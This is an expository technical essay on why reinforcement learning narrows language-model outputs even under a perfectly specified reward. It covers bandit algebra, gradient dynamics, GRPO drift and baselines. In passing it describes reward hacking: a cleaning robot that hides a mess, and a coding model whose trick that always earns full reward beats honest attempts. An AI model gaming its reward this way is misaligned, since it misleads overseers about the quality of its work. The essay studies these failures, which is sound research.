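# Failures of alignment that persist even with a perfectly specified reward

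## Three places where training can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour numerical scores and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Alignment is the problem of making such a system behave as its designers intend. Much of the discussion of how reinforcement learning can undermine alignment concerns bad scores, which reward the model for something nobody wanted. But some failures persist even when every score is correct, and the most obvious is loss of variety.

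*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) analyzes 20,000 stories from four current models, each given five wordings of the request "write a story" a thousand times per wording. Just over half of the stories feature a lighthouse. A character named Elias appears in 26.5% of the stories, and the name is about 900 times as frequent in them as in a collection of contemporary novels. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Of all the stories, 88.3% contain at least one of eleven words.

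Repetition in a model's stories may not be noticeable in any one of them. *Echoes in AI* (2025) illustrates this with GPT-4, which continued a short story by Kafka a hundred times and put a bakery in sixteen of the continuations, a detail that looks inventive at first but mechanical after ten more outputs. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with amateur writers on Reddit who had worked from the same prompts. It concluded that the strongest models come close to human writers on individual stories but lack the variety found across human stories. The study used an automatic measure to pick which of two stories was closer in plot to a reference story. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the measure picked it 80 to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate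 were both written by people, it picked that candidate 31% of the time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 20 models writing in four languages and found that two characters drawn from the same batch of stories had, on average, a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name.

Now suppose that a grader reads such stories one at a time and gives each the score it deserves. A good lighthouse story earns 9 out of 10. A thousand near-copies of it average 9, and so do a thousand different stories of the same quality. The grader has made no mistake, yet the average is the same for a monotonous collection and a varied one. (This is a supposition about the grader. Nobody has shown that the scores behind these particular models were accurate, and Hamilton and Mimno leave the cause of the lighthouses open.)

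### Policy, reward and objective

A few terms make the problem exact. A model's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses outputs, written as a probability for each possible output. A *reward* is a number for a single output that says how good it is. The *objective* is the quantity that training maximises, usually the average reward under the policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces output y, and r(y) is the reward for that output. Each reward applies to a single output, but the objective depends on the whole policy, meaning everything the model might write and how often. A designer can therefore get the reward right and still combine rewards into the wrong objective.

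*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across outputs. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and about 10 bits for one that picks evenly among a thousand answers. *Mode collapse* occurs when a policy concentrates on a few outputs even though others are as good or nearly as good. It usually lowers entropy, but low entropy alone does not prove collapse, since there may be only one good answer.

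The simplest setting for studying all this is the *bandit*, a decision problem with one situation and several options, each with its own reward. The name comes from the slot machine, so the options are called "arms". For a language model, the situation is a fixed prompt and each complete answer is an arm. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, use the bandit because it has no chain of changing circumstances, no difficulty in discovering the options, and no need to work out which early step earned a later reward. They argue that any instability that remains must therefore come from the objective. Strictly, their analysis covers the objective together with gradient ascent, the standard procedure of changing the policy in small steps in the direction that raises the objective fastest.

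The reward for chat models usually comes from human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, people evaluate samples of the model's output, typically by choosing the better of two conversations. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

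In that last step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the average reward for moving away from the *reference model*, a copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This is called the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one takes outputs of the trained model, divides the probability of each under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. A coefficient β scales the penalty. If the reference model wrote a certain story once in a hundred attempts and the trained model writes it every time, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping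 the trained model's outputs near the kind of text on which the reward model learned. How well the penalty protects the variety of outputs is a separate question.

### Wrong reward, wrong objective, failed learning

A reward is *misspecified* when it scores some outputs differently from how the designers would. Kwa and colleagues write the reward used in training as the true value of an output plus an error term, so a perfectly specified reward has zero error for every output. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of the error. Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream because she cares about her health. An assistant that learns from her choice may give vegetables a high reward for their own sake, and keep cooking them when Alice would prefer a healthier ice cream.

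The objective is at fault when every score is right but the policy that maximises the objective is still not the one the designers want. The lighthouse stories would be an example if the supposition about the grader held. Casper and colleagues say that some preferences are inherently distributional, and they mention a simpler example, gender balance. A story about a doctor is fine whether the doctor is male or female, but a model whose doctors are always men has a fault that no single story contains.

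A narrow policy can be better than a varied one. Casper and colleagues imagine an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. So anyone who blames the objective for a collapse first needs an independent account of which policy the designers wanted.

Learning fails when the reward and the objective are both right but training still produces the wrong policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot trained in an office, which may use methods that are dangerous on a factory floor. This can happen even if the office work was scored correctly, because training left the robot's behavior in factories undetermined. Learning can also fail because search never finds a good answer, or because of goal misgeneralization,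 in which a model learns a goal that fits the correct reward in training but departs from it elsewhere.

### A test for telling them apart

A thought experiment can trace a failure to the reward, the learning process or the objective. The first step is to replace the reward with an exact one. The second is to assume perfect exploration, so that training overlooks no output, and perfect optimisation, so that it ends at the policy with the highest objective value in every situation the model will meet. If the bad behaviour disappears after the first step, the reward caused it. If it disappears only after the second, the learning process caused it. If it remains after both, the objective caused it.

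Marklund and colleagues construct a small world with three states: a waiting state worth nothing, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth some large reward M. The agent takes a long time to leave the waiting state, and returns there after reaching the goal. Under the true reward, the best policy is to pass through the intermediate state to the goal. Now suppose the reward for the intermediate state is changed to M/20 because it leads to the goal. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, the best policy is then to stay in the intermediate state for ever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. Optimisation is perfect in both versions, so the difference is entirely due to the reward.

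Mode collapse, by contrast, can come from the target of training rather than the training process. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) apply essentially the same test by asking what the policy would look like if training solved its problem completely. That ideal policy is the *target distribution*. If it is narrow, more computing power, better data and a better algorithm will only bring the model closer to a narrow policy. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the target is often narrow under common settings, even with the KL penalty included. The test is useful in practice because a developer who mistakes a narrow target for weak exploration will spend effort on reaching that target faster.

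Ties for the top score make it harder to say whether the objective is at fault. If a thousand stories share the top score, a policy that always writes one of them has the same average reward as a policy that writes all of them equally often. Both policies are optimal, so whether training collapses onto a single story depends on how it proceeds from its starting point. It seems fair to count this against the objective, since nothing in it favours the varied policy, but a defender of the objective could reasonably assign part of the blame to the training procedure.

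For most of what chat models do, such as writing stories, the test can only be a thought experiment, because nobody has an exact reward. Researchers can run it fully only on artificial problems where they write the reward themselves, and approximately in fields such as mathematics, where they can check answers mechanically.

### How the distinction developed

Amodei and colleagues sorted machine learning accidents by where the process went wrong. First, the designer may write down the wrong formal objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Second, the designer may know the correct objective but lack the resources to evaluate it often, so the system extrapolates badly from a few checks. Third, the formal objective may be correct, but poor training data or a model too limited to represent what it needs may cause harm. The phrase quoted in the first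 case already contains most of the test described above.

The 2016 scheme does not distinguish the reward from the objective built from it. Its wording could cover a collapse of variety, but its two mechanisms for wrong objectives, side effects and reward hacking, both concern outcomes with undeserved scores. The cleaning robot knocks over a vase because the reward does not penalize the breakage, or covers a mess with something opaque because a hidden mess counts as a clean floor. A similar two-way division is still in use. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates failure to satisfy the training objective from an objective that misstates the developer's goal, so wrong scores and a wrong way of averaging them fall into the same category.

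In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) described distribution collapse, the tendency of a language model under reinforcement learning to end up producing a small set of top-scoring texts. They granted that poor exploration and reward hacking make collapse worse, but argued that it is distinct from both. Even if training sampled evenly from all possible texts, the best policy would still put all its probability on the text with the highest reward, because an average can't exceed its largest value. And even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly over every possible text, people would not want a model that produces only that one. Korbak and colleagues attributed the problem to treating a language model as a policy for choosing the best action, when it is also a generative model meant to represent a range of texts.

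Korbak and colleagues proposed splitting alignment into two tasks, defining the distribution of outputs that the designers want and approximating that distribution. Errors in the definition and errors in the approximation then become separate failures with separate remedies. They also acknowledged that in translation or summarisation, their own example, one could argue that only the single best output matters. They replied that a full distribution is useful even there, because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because the single most likely output is often poor and methods that draw on the whole distribution can improve on it.

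A year later Casper and colleagues, including Korbak, listed mode collapse among the ways a policy can turn out badly even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations. They treated it as separate from misgeneralization and from the difficulty of optimising well. They classed collapse as a problem that better methods within RLHF could address, whereas the 2022 paper had concluded that reinforcement learning was not an adequate framework for the task.

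All of this assumes that a perfectly specified reward is one that scores each individual output exactly as the designers would, which is how this line of work uses the term. Such a reward may not reflect what the outputs are like as a set, because it scores them one at a time. Some would reply that a reward that leaves out variety is not perfectly specified if the designers care about variety, and on that view the lighthouse stories are another case of a wrong reward.

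## Why maximising average reward favours a single answer

The case against the objective rests on a few lines of algebra. Take one prompt, a fixed reward r(y) for each possible answer, and let M be the highest of those rewards. The probabilities in a policy add up to 1, so the policy's average reward falls short of M by

$$M - J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl(M - r(y)\bigr)$$

No term on the right is negative, so no policy averages more than M, and a policy reaches M only if it gives zero probability to every answer that scores below M. If just one answer scores M, the only optimal policy gives that answer every time. Korbak and colleagues base on this result their claim that collapse would occur even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward.

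The underlying property is that average reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose a model follows policy π₁ with probability λ and policy π₂ the rest of the time. Then

$$J(\lambda\pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2) = \lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)$$

and the mixture can never beat the better of the two. With three possible answers, the policies form a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same answer. Average reward is a flat sheet over that triangle, tilted towards the best answer, and a tilted flat sheet has its highest point at a corner. The argument applies to each prompt separately, so an optimal model may still answer different prompts differently.

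### An example with three answers

Suppose three answers earn 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20, and the model starts by giving them 50, 30 and 20% of the time.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Contribution to the average | Contribution to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 50% | 0.450 | 0 |
| B | 0.89 | 30% | 0.267 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.20 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| Total | | | 0.757 | 0.143 |

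Moving all the probability to A raises the average from 0.757 to 0.90. Nearly all of that gain comes from dropping C, which everyone would want. Dropping B adds almost nothing, since each percentage point left on B lowers the average by 0.0001, compared with 0.007 for each point left on C. A model that dropped C but kept A and B in their original proportions would average 0.89625. Many designers would accept an average 0.00375 lower to keep a second good answer, but the objective has no term that rewards variety. The optimum therefore gives B zero probability, and would do so even if B scored 0.8999.

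A small change in reward can also completely change the best policy. If B's reward rises from 0.89 to 0.91, the best policy switches from always answering A to always answering B. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose instead that answers with the same reward should be equally probable, and answers with slightly different rewards should have similar probabilities. A policy that maximises average reward violates this standard whenever the rewards differ, however slightly.

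No assignment of scores to single outputs can make a mix of answers the *only* best policy. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that wrote biographies. Only about 7% of them were about women, and the researchers wanted 50%. Suppose they had tried to reach 50% by rewarding each biography separately, with all of them equally well written. If biographies of women scored higher, the best policy would write only those. If they scored lower, it would write none. If the scores were equal, every share from 0 to 100% would be optimal. By the shortfall formula, a mix is optimal only if every answer in it scores M, and then each of those answers is also optimal alone. Repairing the reward instead of the objective therefore requires a reward that depends on more than one output at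 a time.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between a policy that gives answers in proportion to human preferences and one that always gives the most probable of those answers. Maximising the average true reward produces the second policy. The two are the same only if the proportional policy already gives a single answer.

### When several answers tie

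If several answers tie for the top score, always giving one of them is optimal, but so is any mixture of them. The sheet over the triangle is then level along a whole edge, or everywhere if all three answers tie. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves linearity for the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), with log-probabilities from a language model as the reward. It concludes that optimising such a reward without further constraints "inevitably leads to deterministic policies". But its lemma shows only that some deterministic policy is optimal, which doesn't rule out optimal mixtures when tokens tie.

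Ties are normal when a program marks each output as correct (1) or incorrect (0). The average reward is then the share of outputs that are correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a toy model with five possible outputs, the first three of them correct. The untrained model gives those three with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, so its average reward is 0.50. Any policy that gives only correct outputs scores 1, whether it always gives the first or gives the three 20%, 44% and 36% of the time, which preserves their original proportions.

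Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, because the objective only separates correct from incorrect outputs and so leaves infinitely many policies optimal. The KL penalty singles one out in principle, but Dymetman notes that some recent work on training models to reason argues for dropping it. The objective without the penalty therefore matters in practice as well as in theory.

The objective is flat because it is linear in the answer probabilities, and adding a nonlinear term can remove the flatness. One such term is a penalty on the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1/3 for an even split among three. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves that an objective based on correctness alone is flat over all policies that give only correct answers. It then analyses an objective with an added reward for novelty, which introduces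 a penalty on squared probabilities. The best policy under that objective uses every group of similar correct answers and spreads its probability evenly within each group.

When several answers earn exactly the same reward, giving only one of them is optimal, but so is keeping them all. Lanchantin and colleagues infer that the objective causes collapse because giving only one is optimal, which goes too far for exact ties. Their experiments do include a clear tie. They asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format, and gave a reward of 1 to any answer that followed the format. A model could earn the full reward while naming everyone Astrid, a name that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used more than 10% of the time even before they trained it on this task. Ordinary evaluations may not reveal the problem, since a model can often do well on accuracy or in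 comparisons with other models by repeating one good response.

### Regret, exploration and opponents

Bandit theory reaches the same conclusion by counting losses. In a *stochastic* bandit, each arm pays a random amount with a fixed average that the player does not know. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the average of the best arm and that of arm i, and let Tᵢ be the number of times the player chooses arm i in T rounds. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, uses these quantities to define a measure of loss, which in expectation is

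$$R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[T_i]$$

This is called *regret*. The strict term is "pseudo-regret", because it compares average payments instead of the payments the player received. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes it as what the player loses by not choosing the best arm at each step. If the player never changes policy, it equals the shortfall M − J(π) times the number of rounds.

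If A, B and C are treated as arms, a player who alternates between A and B forever loses 0.005 per round on average, which comes to 50 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after a million. By this measure, the loss keeps growing for as long as a player varies among unequal arms, however close they are. Varying among tied arms neither adds to the loss nor reduces it.

Good bandit players try inferior arms only because they don't know which arm is best. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018), a tutorial, describes the player's aim as choosing the best arm as many times as possible. It mentions the obvious method of keeping a running average for each arm and always playing the arm with the highest average, which can permanently abandon the best arm if its first few rewards are low. Exploration protects against this, and its only value is the information it produces.

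As that information accumulates, the player explores less. *On the Problem of Best Arm Retention* (2025) reports that several algorithms keep regret on the order of √(nT), where n is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. Leaving out the constant factor, that is about 173 for three arms after 10,000 rounds, and 1,732 after a million. So a player who starts with no knowledge of the arms does worse at first than the one who alternates between A and B, but far better by the millionth round. Since each choice of B adds 0.01, a regret of 1,732 allows at most about 173,000 choices of B, or 17% of the million rounds. After 100 million rounds the limit is below 2%. The share of choices that go to nearly equal arms shrinks slowly, but it still approaches zero. A player who knows every reward from the start, as in the thought experiment with an exact reward and perfect exploration, has no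 reason to explore.

Mixed policies do remain useful against an opponent. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round once the opponent notices, while one who chooses evenly at random breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. The counterpart in bandit theory is the *adversarial* bandit, in which rewards can follow any sequence and regret compares the player with the best single arm in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) states that randomising is the only way to avoid regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a player with two arms follows a predictable rule, an opponent can set the reward of the arm about to be chosen to 0 and the other to 1. The player then earns nothing, while at least one of the arms pays in at least half the rounds.

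The proof at the start of this section does not cover such a game, because the opponent's reply depends on the policy, and so does the reward for a given choice. In a fixed bandit, as with the grader who scores stories one at a time, the rewards are the same whatever the policy. If the grader instead marked a story down for resembling earlier ones, the rewards would depend on the policy, and a varied policy could be best.

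### GPT-2 and the word "Paris"

Khalifa and colleagues showed early on what maximising reward alone can do to a language model. They trained GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text that contained a chosen word and 0 for any other text, and in one version they used no KL penalty. Before training, "Paris" appeared in about 5 texts out of 10,000. After training, the model wrote texts that began with a word or two and then repeated "Paris" until they ended. One of these texts appeared 99 times in the sample. Others began with "Siemens" or "Plants on" before the same repetition.

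A text that mentioned "Paris" once earned as much as one that mentioned it a hundred times, so a text gained nothing by repeating the word. The repetition probably arose because GPT-2 writes one token at a time, and making "Paris" more probable at every position reduces the risk of finishing without it. If the word had a 10% chance at each of 40 positions, about 1.5% of texts would still miss it. Raising the chance at every position removes most of that risk, and the objective does not penalise the loss of ordinary sentences that results.

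This run is a weak example of failure under a perfect reward, because designers who wanted readable text would not have given "Paris Paris Paris" full reward. In a version that comes closer, Khalifa and colleagues multiplied the reward by the probability that the original GPT-2 gave to the text, so a high score required both the word and a plausible sentence. Many texts can share the top score when only the word counts, but as they point out, this product typically has a single maximum. The model produced a fluent sentence, in the style of a Reuters report, about Donald Trump withdrawing from the Paris climate accord. In a sample of 10,000, it wrote exactly the same text 3,770 times and close variants thousands of times more. When the word was "restaurant", all 10,000 samples were the same fragment of a questionnaire, beginning "Is this restaurant open?"

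## How gradient training picks a winner among equally good answers

When several answers tie for the highest reward, maximising average reward doesn't determine which one a model should give, so the outcome of training depends on the rule used to update the policy. The simplest rule, gradient ascent on the average reward, widens any initial lead in probability that one tied answer has over the others. Whether this happens, and how fast, depends on the algorithm more than some accounts of mode collapse suggest.

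### How the probabilities move

A language model computes a number for each option, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i and pᵢ is its probability. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, since zᵢ − zⱼ = log(pᵢ/pⱼ). A bandit simplifies the problem by giving each complete answer its own logit, whereas a real model writes an answer token by token and its answers share parameters.

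Suppose training raises zᵢ by a tiny amount ε. The probability of answer i then rises by εpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the probability of every other answer k falls by εpᵢpₖ. Multiplying each change by the reward for that answer and adding them up gives the change in average reward, which is εpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the current average. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this effect:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i a_i, \qquad a_i = r_i - \bar r$$

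The quantity aᵢ is the *advantage* of answer i. Training time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. By subtracting one of these equations from another, Sinha and colleagues obtain the rule for any pair of answers:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

A model might give one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30%, and a wrong answer 20%. If each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.8.

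| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second correct | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The two correct answers have the same advantage. The first gets the larger push only because the model already gives it more often, and the push increases its lead.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on bandits of this kind, gives a short proof that when two answers tie for the top score and there is also a worse answer, the probability of the more likely top answer keeps rising relative to the other's. As long as the worse answer has some probability, both top answers have the same positive advantage, so the more likely one always gets the larger update. The post credits *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*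 (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) with the first proof.

A head start can even outweigh a higher reward for a while. Geodesic considers a model that can attempt coding tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a trick that always earns 1. Suppose it starts with 30% honest attempts, 10% tricks and 60% failures. The average reward is 0.34, so the logit for honest attempts rises at 0.138 and the logit for the trick at only 0.066. The trick still wins in the end, because under the exact gradient the policy always converges to the highest reward. (A designer would call this reward misspecified, but the arithmetic is the same for two legitimate answers.)

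### How fast the leader pulls away

Sinha and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their equation supports. They infer from it that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm.

If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the exact gradient does not change the policy. Their statement that the argument "does not depend on rewards being unequal" therefore holds for two tied answers only if some third answer is worse or training is noisy. Two tied answers with exactly equal probabilities also stay equally likely, although they point out that any small disturbance makes the probabilities unequal.

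The claim of exponential growth rests on the log-ratio rising at a steady rate, and it doesn't. Let q be the probability of the wrong answer in the example. The average reward is 1 − q, so each correct answer has an advantage of q, and the log-ratio of the two correct answers rises at

$$q\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

As training removes the wrong answer, it also removes the force that separates the correct ones. The logit equations give the rate at which q shrinks:

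$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -q^2\left[(1-q)^2 + p_1^2 + p_2^2\right]$$

Once q is small, the bracket has a value c between 1.5 and 2. Then 1/q grows at rate c, so q is roughly 1/(ct). Substituting this into the previous expression shows that the log-ratio rises at a rate of about (p₁ − p₂)/(ct). Since the integral of 1/t is log t, the ratio grows as a power of t, with exponent (p₁ − p₂)/c. This exponent approaches 1/2 as p₁ approaches 1, so doubling the ratio eventually takes about four times as much training.

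An exact relation makes this easy to check. Let x be the first answer's share of all correct answers. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$\frac{1-q}{q} = K\,\frac{(2x-1)^3}{x^2(1-x)^2}$$

where the starting point fixes K, here at about 14.06.

| Ratio of the correct answers | Probability of the wrong answer | Training time (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 20% | 0 |
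| 3 to 1 | 2.0% | 32 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.11% | 510 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.0007% | 69,000 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the last three rows correspond to about 320, 5,100 and 690,000 updates. The ratio has no upper limit, so Sinha and colleagues are right about where exact gradient ascent ends in this case. But the model is already 98% accurate when the second answer has a quarter of the correct share, so a developer who stopped there would keep much of the variety.

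The slow rate is a known property of the plain gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shortfall from the maximum reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the same rate calculated above for tied answers. Its analysis assumes a single best answer, as does *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026), which proves convergence for a related method of training a model on its own rewarded outputs. The assumption simplifies the proofs, but it means that such convergence theorems don't cover which of several equally good answers survives.

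### An algorithm that keeps the ratio

A different way of climbing the same objective leaves tied answers alone. The *natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how much it changes the logits. For a softmax policy, as Mei and colleagues show, this amounts to adding to each logit a fixed multiple of that answer's reward. After training time t, each answer has a probability proportional to

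$$p_i(0)\,e^{t r_i}$$

In the example, training multiplies the weight of both correct answers by eᵗ and leaves the wrong answer's weight unchanged. The ratio between the correct answers stays at 5 to 3, so the policy approaches 62.5% for the first and 37.5% for the second. This limit is the *filtered model*, meaning the original model with all incorrect outputs removed and the rest rescaled. Dymetman's policy that preserved the original proportions was another example of a filtered model.

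*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) derives the same form for a policy that starts with all logits at zero. After k steps, the policy's probabilities depend only on the estimated values of the actions, so actions with equal estimates have equal probability.

Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the constant rate rᵢ − rⱼ. Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that the log-ratio evolves linearly in the reward difference, but this does not follow from their theorem, which also includes the probabilities. Under the constant-rate law, answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, while the ratio between answers with nearly equal rewards grows exponentially in favor of the better one. For the answers from the previous section that earned 0.90 and 0.89, the ratio would grow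 tenfold every 230 units of training time.

What happens to exact ties therefore depends on the algorithm. Mei and colleagues describe the natural gradient, the exception here, as the prototype for many practical methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Regularization also matters. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or a KL penalty as long as the objective remains average reward, but including either in the objective changes it and adds new terms to the equation. Their conclusion is much safer for near ties, because any algorithm that maximises average reward must drop the answer worth 0.89.

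### Drift between equals

Everything so far assumes the exact gradient, which would require scoring every possible answer. In practice, the training algorithm samples a few answers, scores them and adjusts the policy based on those scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

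Geodesic simulated a close relative of GRPO on a bandit with two equally good arms and one worse arm. Every run started with the two good arms equally likely, and the exact gradient would have kept them that way. But the sampled runs drifted toward one good arm or the other. An arm that was sampled more often in the first few batches received more reinforcement, which made it more likely to be sampled again. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread between runs.

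Noise can keep reducing the variety of a model's answers even after the model stops making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study policy gradient training with a reward of 1 for a valid path through a network and 0 otherwise, with nothing subtracted from the reward. They prove that once the model gives only valid steps, its expected distance from an even split among those steps never falls as training continues.

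Suppose a model gives one of two correct answers, the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, and the learning rate is η. Sampling the first raises the log-ratio of their probabilities by 0.75η, and sampling the second lowers it by 1.25η. These changes average to zero because the exact gradient is zero. But individual samples still move the log-ratio at random, which tends to carry it away from an even split. When the model gives one answer almost every time, the log-ratio changes more slowly because the other answer is seldom sampled, so the policy spends long periods near these extremes.

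Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer that had to find routes between pairs of points in a random network of 100 nodes. They counted the distinct correct routes in 100 samples for the same pair. The count kept falling after the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, until the model produced a single route for each pair. Further training then also lowered accuracy on new pairs. Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the future reward of each step, preserved variety when it also received rewards for intermediate steps. When it received a reward only for the finished route, its accuracy was close to zero.

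This result arises partly because no average is subtracted from the rewards. If training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as GRPO does, a group in which every answer is correct produces no update, so the drift fades as the errors disappear. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) also links the narrowing of models trained on checkable answers to finite sampling, and uses the term "over-sharpening" for when a model discards many valid solutions.

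Sinha and colleagues ran a GRPO experiment in which noise and an initial lead both affect the outcome. An agent moves across a grid towards two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent found both early in training, but by the end it went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. They attribute this to the agent reaching the first destination more often, which gives that destination a larger total share of the gradient.

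Training on the grid favors some paths over others because paths share moves. A move that keeps many routes to a reward open is more likely to lead an untrained agent to a reward than one that keeps few open, so training reinforces it early. In a simple bandit where each of the 42 paths had its own logit and the same probability, all the paths would get equal pushes and the exact gradient would leave their shares unchanged. This suggests that an answer can gain an advantage merely by being easy to reach.

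### Settling on a worse answer

Sampling can also lead training to settle on an inferior answer, even when every reward is exact. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trace this to the *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before it updates the policy. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing noise. Chung and colleagues show that a low baseline also produces *committal* behaviour, in which the policy quickly becomes nearly deterministic.

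Their simplest example has two arms that always pay 1 and 0, a baseline of −1, and a natural gradient estimated from one draw at a time. Drawing the worse arm earns 0, which is 1 above the baseline, so the algorithm makes that arm more likely. It also divides each update by the probability of the arm drawn, so rare draws have large effects. If a player starts from even odds with a step size of 1 and draws the worse arm every time, that arm's probability rises from 50% to 88%, 96% and then 98.5%. Multiplying these and all the later probabilities together gives the chance that the player never draws the better arm, which is about 41%.

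Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of runs ended on the worse arm, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

The danger disappears in this example if the baseline lies between 0 and 1. The worse arm's reward is then below the baseline, so drawing either arm moves the policy towards the better one. With three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises noise can lie below 0.7, in which case drawing the second arm reinforces it and training may stay there permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees success, though the updates are noisier. However, setting it there requires knowing roughly what rewards the two best arms give, and a player facing unfamiliar arms doesn't know this.

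Mei and colleagues generalise the finding with a measure they call the *committal rate*, which describes how fast the total probability of the other arms shrinks if the algorithm keeps drawing the same arm. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. An algorithm can be certain of reaching the best arm only if this rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so when the probability of drawing another arm falls like 1/t, the algorithm is bound to draw one eventually. If the rate is above 1, the sum of these probabilities is finite and the algorithm may never draw another arm.

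The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, while the sampled natural gradient has an infinite rate. Mei and colleagues prove that with the sampled natural gradient, any arm, including the worst, has some chance of ending up with all the probability. They assume positive, noise-free rewards, so scoring errors can't be the cause. Chung and colleagues prove that the plain gradient converges to the better arm in their two-arm example, but in their simulations it could still remain near the worse arm for a long time when the baseline was negative.

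One remedy is to choose arms during training with a separate sampling rule instead of the policy. Chung and colleagues prove that training converges to the best arm if this rule draws every arm often enough and the updates correct for the difference between the rule and the policy. The minimum probability of drawing an arm may decline over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. This is practical for a bandit with three arms, but much less so for a language model with an enormous number of possible answers.

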